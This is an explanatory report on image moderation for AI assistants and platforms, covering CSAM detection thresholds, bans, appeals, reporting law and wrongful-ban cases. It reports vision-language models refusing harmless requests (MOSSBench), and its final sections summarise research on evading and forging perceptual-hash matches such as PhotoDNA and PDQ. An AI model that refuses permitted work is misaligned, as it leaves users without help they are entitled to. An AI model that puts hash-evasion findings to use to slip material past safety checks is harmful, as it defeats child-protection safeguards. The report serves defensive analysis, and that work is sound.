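Rodriguez and colleagues say one purpose of child-safety classifiers is to protect investigators, whose mental health is at risk from viewing large amounts of traumatic material. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said their work had caused post-traumatic stress and other conditions. The settlement gives some idea of how seriously a company has to take this risk, but it doesn't measure how many people the work harmed.

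In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested two simple remedies in a live review operation at Google. Showing images in greyscale significantly reduced their emotional impact, but blurring them completely made the work difficult. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), Das, Dang and Lease blurred the images and had reviewers uncover only the parts they needed. This reduced reviewers' exposure without making them slower or less accurate. Both studies measured short-term effects, so they don't show whether greyscale or blurring prevents lasting illness.

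A more precise classifier can increase how much abuse each reviewer sees in a day. In the earlier example, OpenAI's old tool flagged 1,000 images and the new one flagged 520, with 200 abusive images in each case. Reviewers see 480 fewer harmless pictures, which saves money and means fewer users have a stranger look at their private photos. But reviewers still see the same 200 abusive images, which now make up 38% of what they look at instead of 20%. If they handle as many images a day as before, each of them will see nearly twice as much abuse.

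Operators can reduce the number of abusive images people see in two ways. They can group copies of a picture by perceptual hash, so that a reviewer judges it only once, and they can skip human review of images that match a hash list. Unfortunately, American case law gives companies a reason to have people review those matches anyway.

### Pausing and closing accounts

Even when an answer is due in seconds, a decision about the user's account can wait for a reviewer, and a temporary measure can fill the gap. For example, OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT in November 2026. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that they appear when someone enters prompts seeking material that sexualises children. ChatGPT already refused to provide such material, and the warnings add a 24-hour pause and an offer of help. Newsroom America adds that specialist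 support stays available during the pause. OpenAI's advisers included the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, and the Australian researcher Joel Scanlan, who had independently assessed how such warnings performed in a trial.

A pause could also give a reviewer time to decide whether anything more should follow. Software can reasonably pause someone on weaker evidence than a permanent ban would need, because a person paused by mistake loses only a day. OpenAI hasn't said whether its reviewers use the pause this way.

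The decision is more complicated when the user reaches the model through another company's app. If someone sends CSAM to OpenAI's models this way, OpenAI tells the developer, who then has a chance to ban the user. If the developer does nothing about a persistent pattern, OpenAI bans the developer. OpenAI asks developers to send a stable, anonymised identifier for each user, because without one, a single person's uploads could cut off everyone who uses the app.

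OpenAI has seen people it banned for illegal activity return with new accounts, and it has investigators who look for them.

### What Anthropic's appeals can tell us

People whose accounts are banned can ask for a review. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 10.6% of the appeals (Anthropic, 2026). These figures cover all of Anthropic's policies, including its rules on which countries may use Claude, so they don't measure image moderation in particular.

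They do show why appeals are the natural place for people. The bans come to about 63,000 a day. If a careful decision takes five minutes and a reviewer does six hours of such work a day, reviewing every ban would take about 875 people, seven days a week. Reviewing only the appeals, about 2,200 a day, would take 30. (The five minutes is a guess, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of the work its staff do by hand.)

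The 10.6% error rate covers only the 3.5% of bans that were appealed. Someone who has done nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than someone who opened a thousand accounts to send spam, so the error rate is probably lower among unappealed bans. The total number of mistaken bans would be 42,000, or 0.4% of all bans, if every unappealed ban was correct, and 1.2 million if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones.

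Even this wide range depends on the appeal decisions being correct. A reviewer can uphold a mistaken ban, just as Meta at first upheld the mistaken removal of the Colombian cartoon. A reviewer can also lift a ban that was right at the time, for example because the owner has since shown that someone else had taken over the account. Some of the appeals will also concern bans from the year before.

Anthropic could estimate the actual error rate of its bans by reviewing a random sample of them, whether or not anyone appealed. With a sample of 1,000 and a true error rate of 2%, the estimate would usually fall between about 1.1% and 2.9%, which would be far more informative than the count of appeals. At five minutes per ban, the review would take one person about 83 hours, or 14 six-hour working days. The operator of an input gate needs the error rate for bans that began with an image, which a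 separate sample of those bans would provide.

### When a company has to report

A reviewer's judgment can also trigger a legal duty to report. US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires a provider to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of it. Once a trained reviewer has looked at a file and judged it to be CSAM, the provider would struggle to deny having that knowledge. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer.

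The same section doesn't require providers to monitor their users or search for such material. A company that never looks may therefore have nothing to report, which is probably part of the reason that, as ROOST observes, thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing.

The duty applies to providers of electronic communication services and remote computing services. Federal law defines a remote computing service as computer storage or processing that a company offers to the public. A hosted assistant that accepts uploads seems to fit that definition well, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Runway all report to NCMEC. A model that someone runs on a home computer is different because no provider receives the image.

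OpenAI's guide recommends that a report include, along with the image, whatever helps NCMEC identify the suspect and find the right jurisdiction, such as IP addresses and device IDs. It also recommends keeping records in case the police ask for more. All of this can happen hours after the gate has blocked the image.

### Did an employee open the file?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government but not by private companies. Under a doctrine the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the police may repeat a private party's search but need a warrant to go further. An officer who opens an image that a reviewer at the company has already opened learns nothing new. If software has compared the image's hash but nobody at the company has opened the file, the officer may be the first person to see it, and American appeals courts disagree on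 whether opening it goes further than the company's search.

| Case | What the company did | What the court decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Ackerman* (Tenth Circuit, 2016) | AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email | NCMEC acted as part of the government and went too far by opening the email and all four |
| *Reddick* (Fifth Circuit, 2018) | Microsoft's software matched files in online storage | The police could open the files |
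| *Miller* (Sixth Circuit, 2020) | Google's software matched files in a Gmail account | The police could open the files |
| *Wilson* (Ninth Circuit, 2021) | Google's software matched four email attachments | The police needed a warrant |
| *Maher* (Second Circuit, 2024) | Google's software matched an uploaded file | The police went further than Google, but the evidence stood because they had acted in good faith |

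The courts that sided with the police relied on the accuracy of hash matching. If a match makes it almost certain what a file shows, opening the file reveals nothing new. The false matches between portraits that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found don't refute this for a typical case, but a defence lawyer could ask about them.

In *Wilson*, the government argued that a Google employee had at some point viewed an identical image. The court wasn't persuaded, because nobody at Google had opened Wilson's own files. An operator that has staff review one copy on behalf of all the others is kinder to its reviewers, but the police may then need a warrant for each of the other copies in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers.

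None of the five cases involved an AI assistant, but their reasoning concerns who had seen the file, and that question applies equally to an image in a chat. The government has a weaker argument when a classifier flagged the image, because nobody may ever have looked at a novel image, whereas a match means that someone once looked at the listed image and confirmed it. An operator that can review only some of its reports by hand should therefore start with the classifier's flags and record who opened which file. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, that would have meant reviewing 2,018 reports instead of 15,079.

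Congress has a further reason not to order companies to search. If the law compelled a company to search, the company might count as an agent of the government, and a court could then throw out evidence the company found without a warrant.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain does require some services to search. Its regulator, Ofcom, extended its hash-matching rules in November 2026 to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. (IWF is short for the Internet Watch Foundation, whose evidence helped to shape the rules.)

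These rules rest on the Online Safety Act, which was written mainly for services where users can come across what others have posted. Ofcom explained in an open letter in November 2024 that this includes chatbots that users make and share. A photo that someone sends privately to a model reaches no other user, so the hash-matching rules don't seem to cover it. They could cover shared conversations and public galleries of generated images, which other users can see. The British government said in February 2026 that it wanted to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, so operators may not be able to rely on this distinction for long.

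In the EU, the difficulty in 2026 was whether companies were allowed to scan private communications for child abuse. EU privacy rules generally restrict the processing of these communications, but a temporary exemption let companies scan them voluntarily. Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* (2026) lists messaging, webmail and internet telephony among the services the exemption covered.

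The exemption lapsed after 3 April 2026. Parliament had wanted a shorter and narrower extension than the European Commission proposed, and talks with the member states failed. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) records that Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal in the final vote by 311 to 228, with 92 abstentions. A new regulation restored the exemption on 31 July, and it now runs until 3 April 2028.

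During a similar gap that began in late 2020, reports to NCMEC from accounts in the EU fell by 58% in 18 weeks, according to the IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety*. The IWF campaigns for a permanent law, but it sensibly reads the fall as companies finding less because they stopped looking, while the abuse continued. The effect in 2026 may have been smaller, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. The IWF also notes that the law didn't explicitly forbid detection during the gap, though companies had no clear permission for it.

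An ordinary chat with an assistant probably falls outside both the restriction and the exemption. EU telecoms law defines an interpersonal communications service as one through which people exchange information with other people they choose, and a model isn't a person. The operator still has to justify its scanning under the EU's general data protection law, which applies to any personal data and didn't lapse in April. Some parts of an assistant may also come under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Anthropic says the Act covers some aspects of Claude.ai but not others.

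A group chat that includes an assistant is harder to classify. Its members send pictures to one another as well as to the model, so the operator may be running a messaging service and may then need the exemption to scan what members send.

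## What does a wrong decision cost, and where should the threshold sit?

Most of a gate's flags will probably be wrong because so few uploads violate a rule. Suppose an assistant receives 10 million images a day, 100 of them violating. A gate with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 90 violating images and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags would be correct (its precision). To flag equal numbers of each, it would need a false positive rate of about 9 in a million, more than a hundred times lower.

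Precision may be even lower in practice. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers voluntary scanning for child abuse, records that Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM. That is about 1 in 370,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 in the example. The true share is higher, because Microsoft can count only what it found. At 1 in 370,000, the same check would have a precision of about 0.2%.

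Whether 10,000 false positives a day are too many depends on what the operator does to the people who sent those images.

### When is it worth acting?

Let p be the probability that an image violates the rule, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If the operator acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Doing nothing costs p × C_FN on average. Acting is the better choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

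act when p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other, so the operator doesn't have to put an absolute value on either. If a missed image is 999 times as bad as a needless refusal, the gate should refuse when p exceeds 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.001. If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as a missed ban, the operator should ban only when p exceeds 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. An image with a 5% chance of being abusive therefore justifies a refusal but not a ban.

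A missed ban does much less harm than a missed refusal because, when only the ban is missed, the refusal has already prevented the harmful answer. The table applies the harm values for bans and refusals to the flags in the example. The columns use different units, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| | Refuse the image | Ban the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of one false positive | 1 | 9 |
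| Cost of one false negative | 999 | 1 |
| Threshold for p | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| Harm avoided by 90 correct flags | 89,910 | 90 |
| Harm done by 10,000 wrong flags | 10,000 | 90,000 |

A check with a precision below 1% is well worth having if its flags lead to refusals, but it does a thousand times more harm than good if they lead to automatic bans.

The same reasoning shows when to ask a person. Suppose a review costs 0.05 in the units of the last column and the reviewer is always right. On average, leaving the account alone costs p and banning it costs 9 × (1 − p), so review has the lowest average cost when p is between 0.05 and about 0.994. Few classifiers are reliable enough to justify 99.4% confidence, so a person should check nearly every ban.

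### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule needs a calibrated probability, meaning that 30% of the images with p = 0.3 violate the policy. A classifier's raw score is seldom calibrated for the traffic it screens. Suppose engineers trained and calibrated a classifier on a set in which half the images were abusive, and it gives an upload a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. On a service where 1 image in 100,000 is abusive, the operator has to divide those odds by about 100,000. The resulting probability is roughly 0.1%, barely enough for a refusal under the costs above. A ban would need a score of about 0.999999, and engineers have probably not checked the calibration to that precision.

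A low threshold is also hard to check. To confirm that one in a thousand images near the refusal threshold is abusive, reviewers would have to look at 10,000 of them to find about ten. Small operators depend on the figures that the classifier's developer publishes, which are usually very few. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, write that without such figures, safety teams set thresholds incorrectly, put reviewers in the wrong places and sometimes abandon the tool. They suggest that a trusted body such as NCMEC run a closed test server, so that developers could get error rates without handling the images.

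A harder problem is that the operator sets the threshold but doesn't bear most of the harm from wrong decisions. A missed image can harm a child, and a wrongful ban harms an innocent user. Suppose a wrongful ban does nine times as much harm as a missed image, but the operator gives full weight to the missed image and counts only a hundredth of the harm to the user. Its threshold is then 0.09 ÷ 1.09, so it will ban people when there is about an 8% chance that they broke the rules. US law creates a similar incentive to report users, since it fines companies that knowingly fail to report but sets no fine for reporting too much.

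### Two fathers and their photos

The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes the harm a false positive can cause. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the newspaper calls Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to keep track of the problem. A nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment, and Mark's wife sent some to the doctor. Mark's phone also backed up the photos to Google, where a classifier for novel CSAM flagged them.

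Two days later Google disabled Mark's account. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, as well as his phone number, because Google was his phone company. Without the number and the email address, he couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts. Google rejected his appeal within days. Meanwhile, the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in the account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't tell Mark, because his phone number and email no longer worked.

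The next day, the same thing began to happen to a father in Houston, whose paediatrician had asked for photos of an infection. He was buying a house when his email stopped working. A detective cleared him after seeing his messages to the doctor. Google did not restore either account, even after Mark sent the company the police report.

A higher threshold would probably not have prevented this. The reporter saw Mark's photos and found the decision to flag them understandable, since they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. Google also required a human check before any report. Its head of child safety said the reviewers hadn't seen a rash or redness. She said a later search of the account had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it probably showed a family moment one morning. According to EFF, a US digital rights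 group, Google employees looked through his entire collection of family photos.

The police knew why the pictures were taken, but the reviewers apparently did not. An assistant is better placed than the reviewers were, because a worried parent will normally type a question about the rash. But an offender can type the same question, so the text can lower p without settling the matter.

Google made its mistake far more harmful by refusing to restore the accounts. If a permanent wrongful ban does nine times as much harm as a missed ban, but one reversed within a day does only as much harm as a missed ban, a working appeals process lowers the threshold for banning from 0.9 to 0.5. An operator that wants to ban people on weaker evidence therefore has to correct its mistakes quickly. Google now promises to review appeals in child-abuse cases up to twice.

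The two fathers' cases can't be used to estimate an error rate. Google filed more than 600,000 reports in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). The two cases are known only because the fathers spoke about an accusation that most people would keep quiet about.

### Wrongful bans at Meta

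The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that over 500 users contacted the broadcaster in 2025 about bans from Instagram and Facebook, often for supposed child sexual exploitation, and that more than 36,000 people had signed a petition. A 21-year-old woman in Texas lost her account for about two weeks. Meta never told her which post led to the ban, and she could only guess that it was a photo of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC asked about it.

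Meta banned a former teacher in London in May. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed and upheld the ban in June. Instagram apologised and restored his account at the end of July, but Meta banned him again hours after the BBC contacted the company about him.

A mistaken ban can also spread to a person's other accounts. Meta (2026) told the US Senate that when it disables an account for a severe violation of this kind, it also works to disable linked accounts and stops the device from opening new ones. This makes sense against offenders who keep spare accounts, but ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* describes the owner of a children's gym in California who lost the gym's accounts, his personal account and one for his dog.

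Meta has acknowledged wrongly banning some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. The complaints don't establish whether there is one, because nobody has checked most of them and many concern other rules. They are also consistent with a low error rate. Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts in connection with sexualised comments and imagery involving children, so even a 1% error rate would mean 6,350 wrongly removed accounts.

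The complaints continued into 2026. In June the Oversight Board raised "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*). *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) adds that when people appeal, they often deal with AI again. Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and find 10% more violations, according to *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times story. If so, the tools are an improvement, but Meta didn't give its staff's error rate. A 13% cut would lower an error rate of 10% to 8.7%, or one of 1% to 0.87%.

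The European Commission has collected error ratios from several companies for 2024, but each company counted something different.

| Company | Error ratio | What counted as an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | A hash match that a reviewer didn't confirm |
| Meta | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | An action that Meta reversed after an appeal |
| Yubo, a social app | 13% | A flag for grooming or new CSAM on which moderators took no action |
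| Microsoft | None | Too little data to calculate a ratio |

Meta's figure, like Anthropic's count of overturned bans, leaves out every mistake that nobody appealed. Users appealed about 76,900 of the 1.5 million actions. If the unappealed actions were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Meta would have made about 35,000 mistakes instead of 1,800. Yubo's 13% may describe a good system, since its classifiers look for new material and a moderator sees each flag before anything happens to the user.

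### Amazon's million reports

Amazon provided the clearest example of using one threshold both to remove material and to report it. In 2025, before training AI models on pictures and videos from the public web, it compared the files with hashes of known CSAM. It removed every match and reported it to NCMEC, making 1,098,047 reports that year.

The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, quotes Amazon as saying that it intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives. This was sensible for cleaning training data, because deleting a harmless picture from billions does almost no harm, while leaving in an abusive one could teach a model to produce more. But each report takes up NCMEC's and the police's time, so reporting needs a much higher threshold or a person to check the picture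 first.

People at Amazon later reviewed the detections. Amazon (2026) told Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Chuck Grassley that 4,376 were CSAM and that the other 99.6% were false positives, which it had retracted. Checking all the detections before reporting them, at one minute each, would have taken about 18,300 hours, or a year's work for around a dozen people.

In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon wrote that it had scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, the false positive rate was below 0.06%, which is better than the 0.1% in the example. The precision was still only 0.4%, because so little of the public web is CSAM. Google's hash matching was right more than 99% of the time. Amazon hasn't published its distance limit, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the threshold and how much from the hashes or the pictures.

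Besides their low precision, the reports lacked details police needed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises NCMEC's finding that police could act on none of the 1.1 million, because the reports didn't identify a suspect or a place. Police couldn't use even the 4,376 correct ones until Amazon added web addresses where it could.

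The reports also distorted public statistics. NCMEC counted 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but Amazon has since retracted nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total. A researcher writing for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, recalls wondering what an early figure of 380,000 reports from Amazon meant. When Bloomberg published its investigation, she concluded that every report had flagged known images of real victims. Her conclusion was reasonable given what Amazon had said, but it was wrong for 99.6% of the reports.

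Amazon now has people confirm each detection from the public web before reporting it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

### How many reports can the police use?

Germany publishes unusually clear figures. The interior ministry, the federal police and the commissioner on child sexual abuse report that the federal police received 205,728 NCMEC reports in 2024, of which 106,353 (52%) were relevant under German criminal law (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). A paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the head of the federal police said that his officers passed about 16,000 cases to state authorities in 2024, and that 75% of leads currently identify a suspect.

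Critics and detectives interpret such numbers differently. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning private messages, argues that the reports mostly create noise. He points out that the European Commission can't link them to a specific number of convictions. The detectives' union BDK says that a considerable share of German investigations into child abuse images begins with these reports, and that about 100,000 relevant reports a year are a great help.

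Some of the 48% of reports that were irrelevant were not false positives, because NCMEC works under US law and a picture can be illegal there but legal in Germany. Police can also combine several reports about one suspect, so the share of useful reports could be higher than the 8% that the 16,000 cases suggest, though a relevant report may never lead to an arrest. Breyer is right that the link to convictions is missing, but that is partly because some governments didn't supply usable data, and it doesn't show that the reports achieve nothing.

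A report can also be useless even when it describes a real crime. NCMEC at first judged that it could not act on more than 90% of the 2025 reports from X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, because they contained too little information about the user. X.AI later resubmitted them with more details. Police gave feedback on some of Snapchat's reports and found over 80% of those unusable. An operator that reports uploads may therefore gain as much from recording the right information about the sender as from a better classifier.

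A false or trivial report also does more harm when more reports are waiting in the queue, which the simple threshold rule doesn't account for. Meta acknowledges in its letter that police in many countries can receive more reports than they can handle. It disputes much of NCMEC's criticism and attributes part of the overload to a coding error at NCMEC that sent low-priority reports straight to US investigators. Meta says fixing the error cut the non-CSAM reports reaching those investigators by about 45%.

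### What a mistake costs at the gate

A mistaken refusal normally delays the user by a few seconds, whereas a false report can lead to a search warrant. The operator should therefore decide separately whether to refuse and whether to report, even when both decisions start from the same score. OpenAI's guide for developers lists blocking content, sending it to a reviewer and intervening on an account as separate uses of a moderation result.

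The harm from a miss varies even more than the harm from a needless refusal. If the gate wrongly lets through a picture of a wound in a private chat, the only person who sees it is the one who took it. That miss is no worse than a needless refusal, so the threshold should be at least 0.5. In an image editor, a single miss can give someone a fake nude of a colleague to send to everyone she knows. If that is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold falls to 0.01. An operator can therefore reasonably use a lower threshold for the same portrait in an image editor than in a chat that only answers in text.

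Such misuse is common enough to matter. NCMEC's 2025 figures include over 30,000 reports of users who uploaded a file with a text prompt, trying to create abuse images, and over 145,000 reports of users who engaged with or altered a CSAM file using generative AI without a text prompt.

Some users send a model thousands of images through software, so even a small miss rate lets through many harmful answers. But a user who sends many abusive images gives the check many chances to flag one. Suppose one user in 100,000 sends abusive images, and the check has the 90% recall and 0.1% false positive rate from the example. A flag is 900 times as likely on an abusive image as on a harmless one. After one flag, the probability that the user is sending abusive images is about 0.9%. After flags on two unrelated images, it is about 89%.

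Flagged images should count as separate evidence only if they are unrelated. Mark took several photos of the same swelling, and a classifier that misjudges one will probably misjudge them all. Counting each photo separately would quickly put an innocent parent over the threshold for a ban, so the operator should group similar pictures and count each group once.

Needless refusals most affect people whose work involves disturbing pictures. A doctor may want help describing an injury, a journalist may want to check where a photo of a bombing was taken, and a lawyer may need to sort evidence. If the gate wrongly flags 5% of lawful pictures of injuries, a lawyer with 2,000 such pictures from a crime scene will have about 100 refused. Sending the same files again won't help, because the classifier will give them the same scores. For lawful categories such as gore, an operator could set a higher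 threshold for verified hospitals, newsrooms and law firms. It can't do that for CSAM, because the law makes no exception for ordinary professional customers.

### When the model itself refuses

A harmless picture can pass the gate and still get no answer, because the model itself is trained to refuse dangerous requests. In *MOSSBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested 20 vision-language models on 300 harmless requests, each with a picture. They chose requests that models were likely to refuse, for example because something in the picture looked dangerous but wasn't. The worst model refused 76% of them. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

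The 76% figure doesn't predict the rate in everyday use, because ordinary requests contain far fewer traps, and it comes from 2024 models that companies have since replaced. The trade-off the researchers found is more likely to have lasted. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests is like lowering a threshold and can produce the same kind of false positives.

An operator can measure over-refusal on its own service by running a set of harmless pictures like those its users send, once with the gate and once without. The set has to be large, because even if the gate refuses none of 3,000 pictures, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. Comparing the two runs shows whether to fix the gate or the model. If the gate refuses 0.1% of harmless pictures and the model refuses 2% of the rest, the service refuses about 2.1% in total, and loosening the gate would hardly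 reduce that.

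## How well do image checks hold against people who try to get past them?

The error rates in earlier sections mostly apply to people who aren't trying to evade the check. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture through can change it and try again. How often that works depends mainly on what they can find out about the check and how much they are willing to degrade the picture.

### The Christchurch video

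On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. According to the company's account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the broadcast lasted 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views while live. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then it had about 4,000 views, and someone had posted a link to a copy on the message board 8chan.

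Facebook's classifiers missed the broadcast. Rosen explains that such attacks are rare, so the classifiers had too few similar videos to learn from. The footage also resembles video games, and if a classifier flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers could miss the one real attack among them.

Facebook then had to rely on matching. According to Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand* (2019), it hashed the original so that its software would remove similar copies. In the first 24 hours, the software blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload, and Facebook removed about 300,000 more after people had posted them. Of the copies Facebook found that day, matching therefore stopped about 80% before anyone could see them. It stopped a smaller share of all copies, because the total excludes those Facebook never found.

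The 300,000 copies got through because people kept changing the video, and Facebook found over 800 visually distinct versions. Rosen blames part of this on a core group who kept uploading edited copies to defeat the software, but many other people made matching harder without meaning to. They filmed a television with a phone or recorded their screen, and websites re-cut the footage to attract visitors. Official propaganda from groups such as ISIS had been easier to match because few people outside a small following shared it. Software that has matched one kind of material well may therefore do worse on another.

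Facebook responded by adding experimental software that compared the audio, because a screen recording can change the picture beyond recognition but keep the soundtrack. It also shared the 800 versions through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the industry body that runs the shared database of terrorist material. GIFCT's *Transparency Report* (2019) describes a separate "crisis bank" for the Christchurch footage and a new emergency procedure, the Content Incident Protocol.

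Under the current version of that procedure, GIFCT's board declares an incident, and member companies can then add hashes of the attacker's footage to the database. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists two declarations in 2025 and seven between January and September 2026.

It's hard to tell how well this works. The first test was an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in October 2019, which the gunman streamed on Twitch. Companies shared hashes of only 36 distinct videos, according to News Sniffer's *Germany shooting*, an archived news report. The smaller number may only mean that fewer people tried to spread the footage. GIFCT and the companies declined to say how many people had seen it or how many copies their software had removed.

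The Christchurch footage still circulates. It made up 38% of the content that people referred to New Zealand's violent extremism team in 2024, according to the country's Department of Internal Affairs. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts 90,772 hashes with the Christchurch label. (That doesn't mean 90,772 versions, since the database holds about six hashes for every distinct item.)

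### Can someone fool a perceptual hash on purpose?

Three groups of researchers have given answers that seem to contradict one another.

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested PDQ and four other perceptual hashes on photos from ImageNet, a public research collection. They managed to alter more than 99.9% of the photos so that the hashes no longer matched but the photos still showed the same thing. They assumed an attacker could look up the hashes of any number of altered photos.

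An operator could respond by loosening the match limit. Jain and colleagues estimated the downside of doing this on WhatsApp with a list of 100,000 images. WhatsApp's users shared 4.5 billion images a day in 2017.

| PDQ match limit | Harmless images wrongly flagged a day |
| --- | --- |
| 70 | About 1 million |
| 85 | About 130 million |
| 90 | About 1.6 billion |

Even the loosest limit didn't stop the attack, although the changes to the photos became more visible. These figures are a good argument against relying on a looser limit alone to stop deliberate evasion, because loosening it also causes many more false matches. They don't describe PDQ as platforms use it, since Meta recommends a limit of 31, where false matches are far rarer.

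Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion about PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They argued that earlier researchers had ignored the limits a real attacker faces, so they limited their attacks to about 5,000 look-ups per picture and a small visible change. Under those conditions, they never forced a false match. Evasion succeeded for at most 1% of pictures with PDQ and 28% with NeuralHash, but 92% with PhotoDNA.

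*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, March 2026) gave the first full mathematical description of a function that produces the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. The researchers used it to cause both misses and false matches in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or near 100%. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the attacks work on the version in use.

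| Study | What the attacker could use | Caused a miss | Forced a false match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues | Unlimited look-ups | Over 99.9% | Not tested |
| Madden and colleagues | About 5,000 look-ups, small visible change | 1% (PDQ), 28% (NeuralHash), 92% (PhotoDNA) | 0% |
| Deryck and colleagues | Full description of PhotoDNA | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |

Differences in how much access attackers had explain much of the disagreement between results, and the attacks on PDQ give the clearest comparison. With the same cap on visible change, the 2021 attack succeeded on 73% of photos and the 2024 attacks on at most 1%. But the 2021 attack could use up to 8 million look-ups per photo, 1,600 times as many as the 2024 attacks.

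Without the cap, the 2021 success rate against PDQ rises from 73% to 100%, because the remaining photos needed a more noticeable change. Someone who only wants the model to recognise what a picture shows may accept a fairly ugly copy, so a strict cap can make a hash look safer than it is.

The studies also define success differently. Madden and colleagues counted an evasion only if at least 30% of the bits changed, or 77 of PDQ's 256. Under Meta's limit, a picture already fails to match when 32 bits differ, so the 1% figure probably understates how often PDQ would fail in practice.

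The design of the hash matters as well as access, because PhotoDNA did far worse than PDQ under identical limits. A 92% evasion rate is also hard to reconcile with Madden and colleagues' conclusion that all three hashes are notably robust. As a defence, they flipped 10% of the hash bits at random, which cut the evasion rate for PhotoDNA to 27%. But with PDQ, this would use up about 26 of the 31 differences that Meta's limit allows, so the system would miss many watermarked copies that it now catches.

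Hash matching is unreliable against senders who have some skill and a reason to hide, but it still works against the many people who send known images without trying to disguise them. It led to most of Anthropic's reports in the first half of 2026. Deryck and colleagues' conclusion that PhotoDNA is unreliable for detecting illegal content is therefore too broad if applied to matching in general.

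The false matches may be the more worrying result. Someone could send an innocent person a harmless picture that matches a listed one, and automatic reporting would then make that person a suspect, though a reviewer who opened the file would see the mistake. Deryck and colleagues also recovered the rough shapes of a picture from its PhotoDNA hash, so operators should protect hash lists as sensitive data.

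### Apple's plan to check photos on the phone

Apple announced its plan to look for CSAM in iCloud photos in August 2021. Most companies run such checks on their own servers, but Apple wanted the user's phone to do the first part. Apple (2021) describes the steps:

1. The phone computes the NeuralHash of each photo on its way to iCloud and compares it with an encrypted list.
2. The phone attaches an encrypted result to the photo. It can't read the result, so it never learns whether the photo matched.
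3. Apple's servers can read the results only for matching photos, and only after an account has about 30 of them.
4. A second, independent perceptual hash on the server checks the matching photos.
5. A person looks at low-resolution copies before Apple reports anyone.

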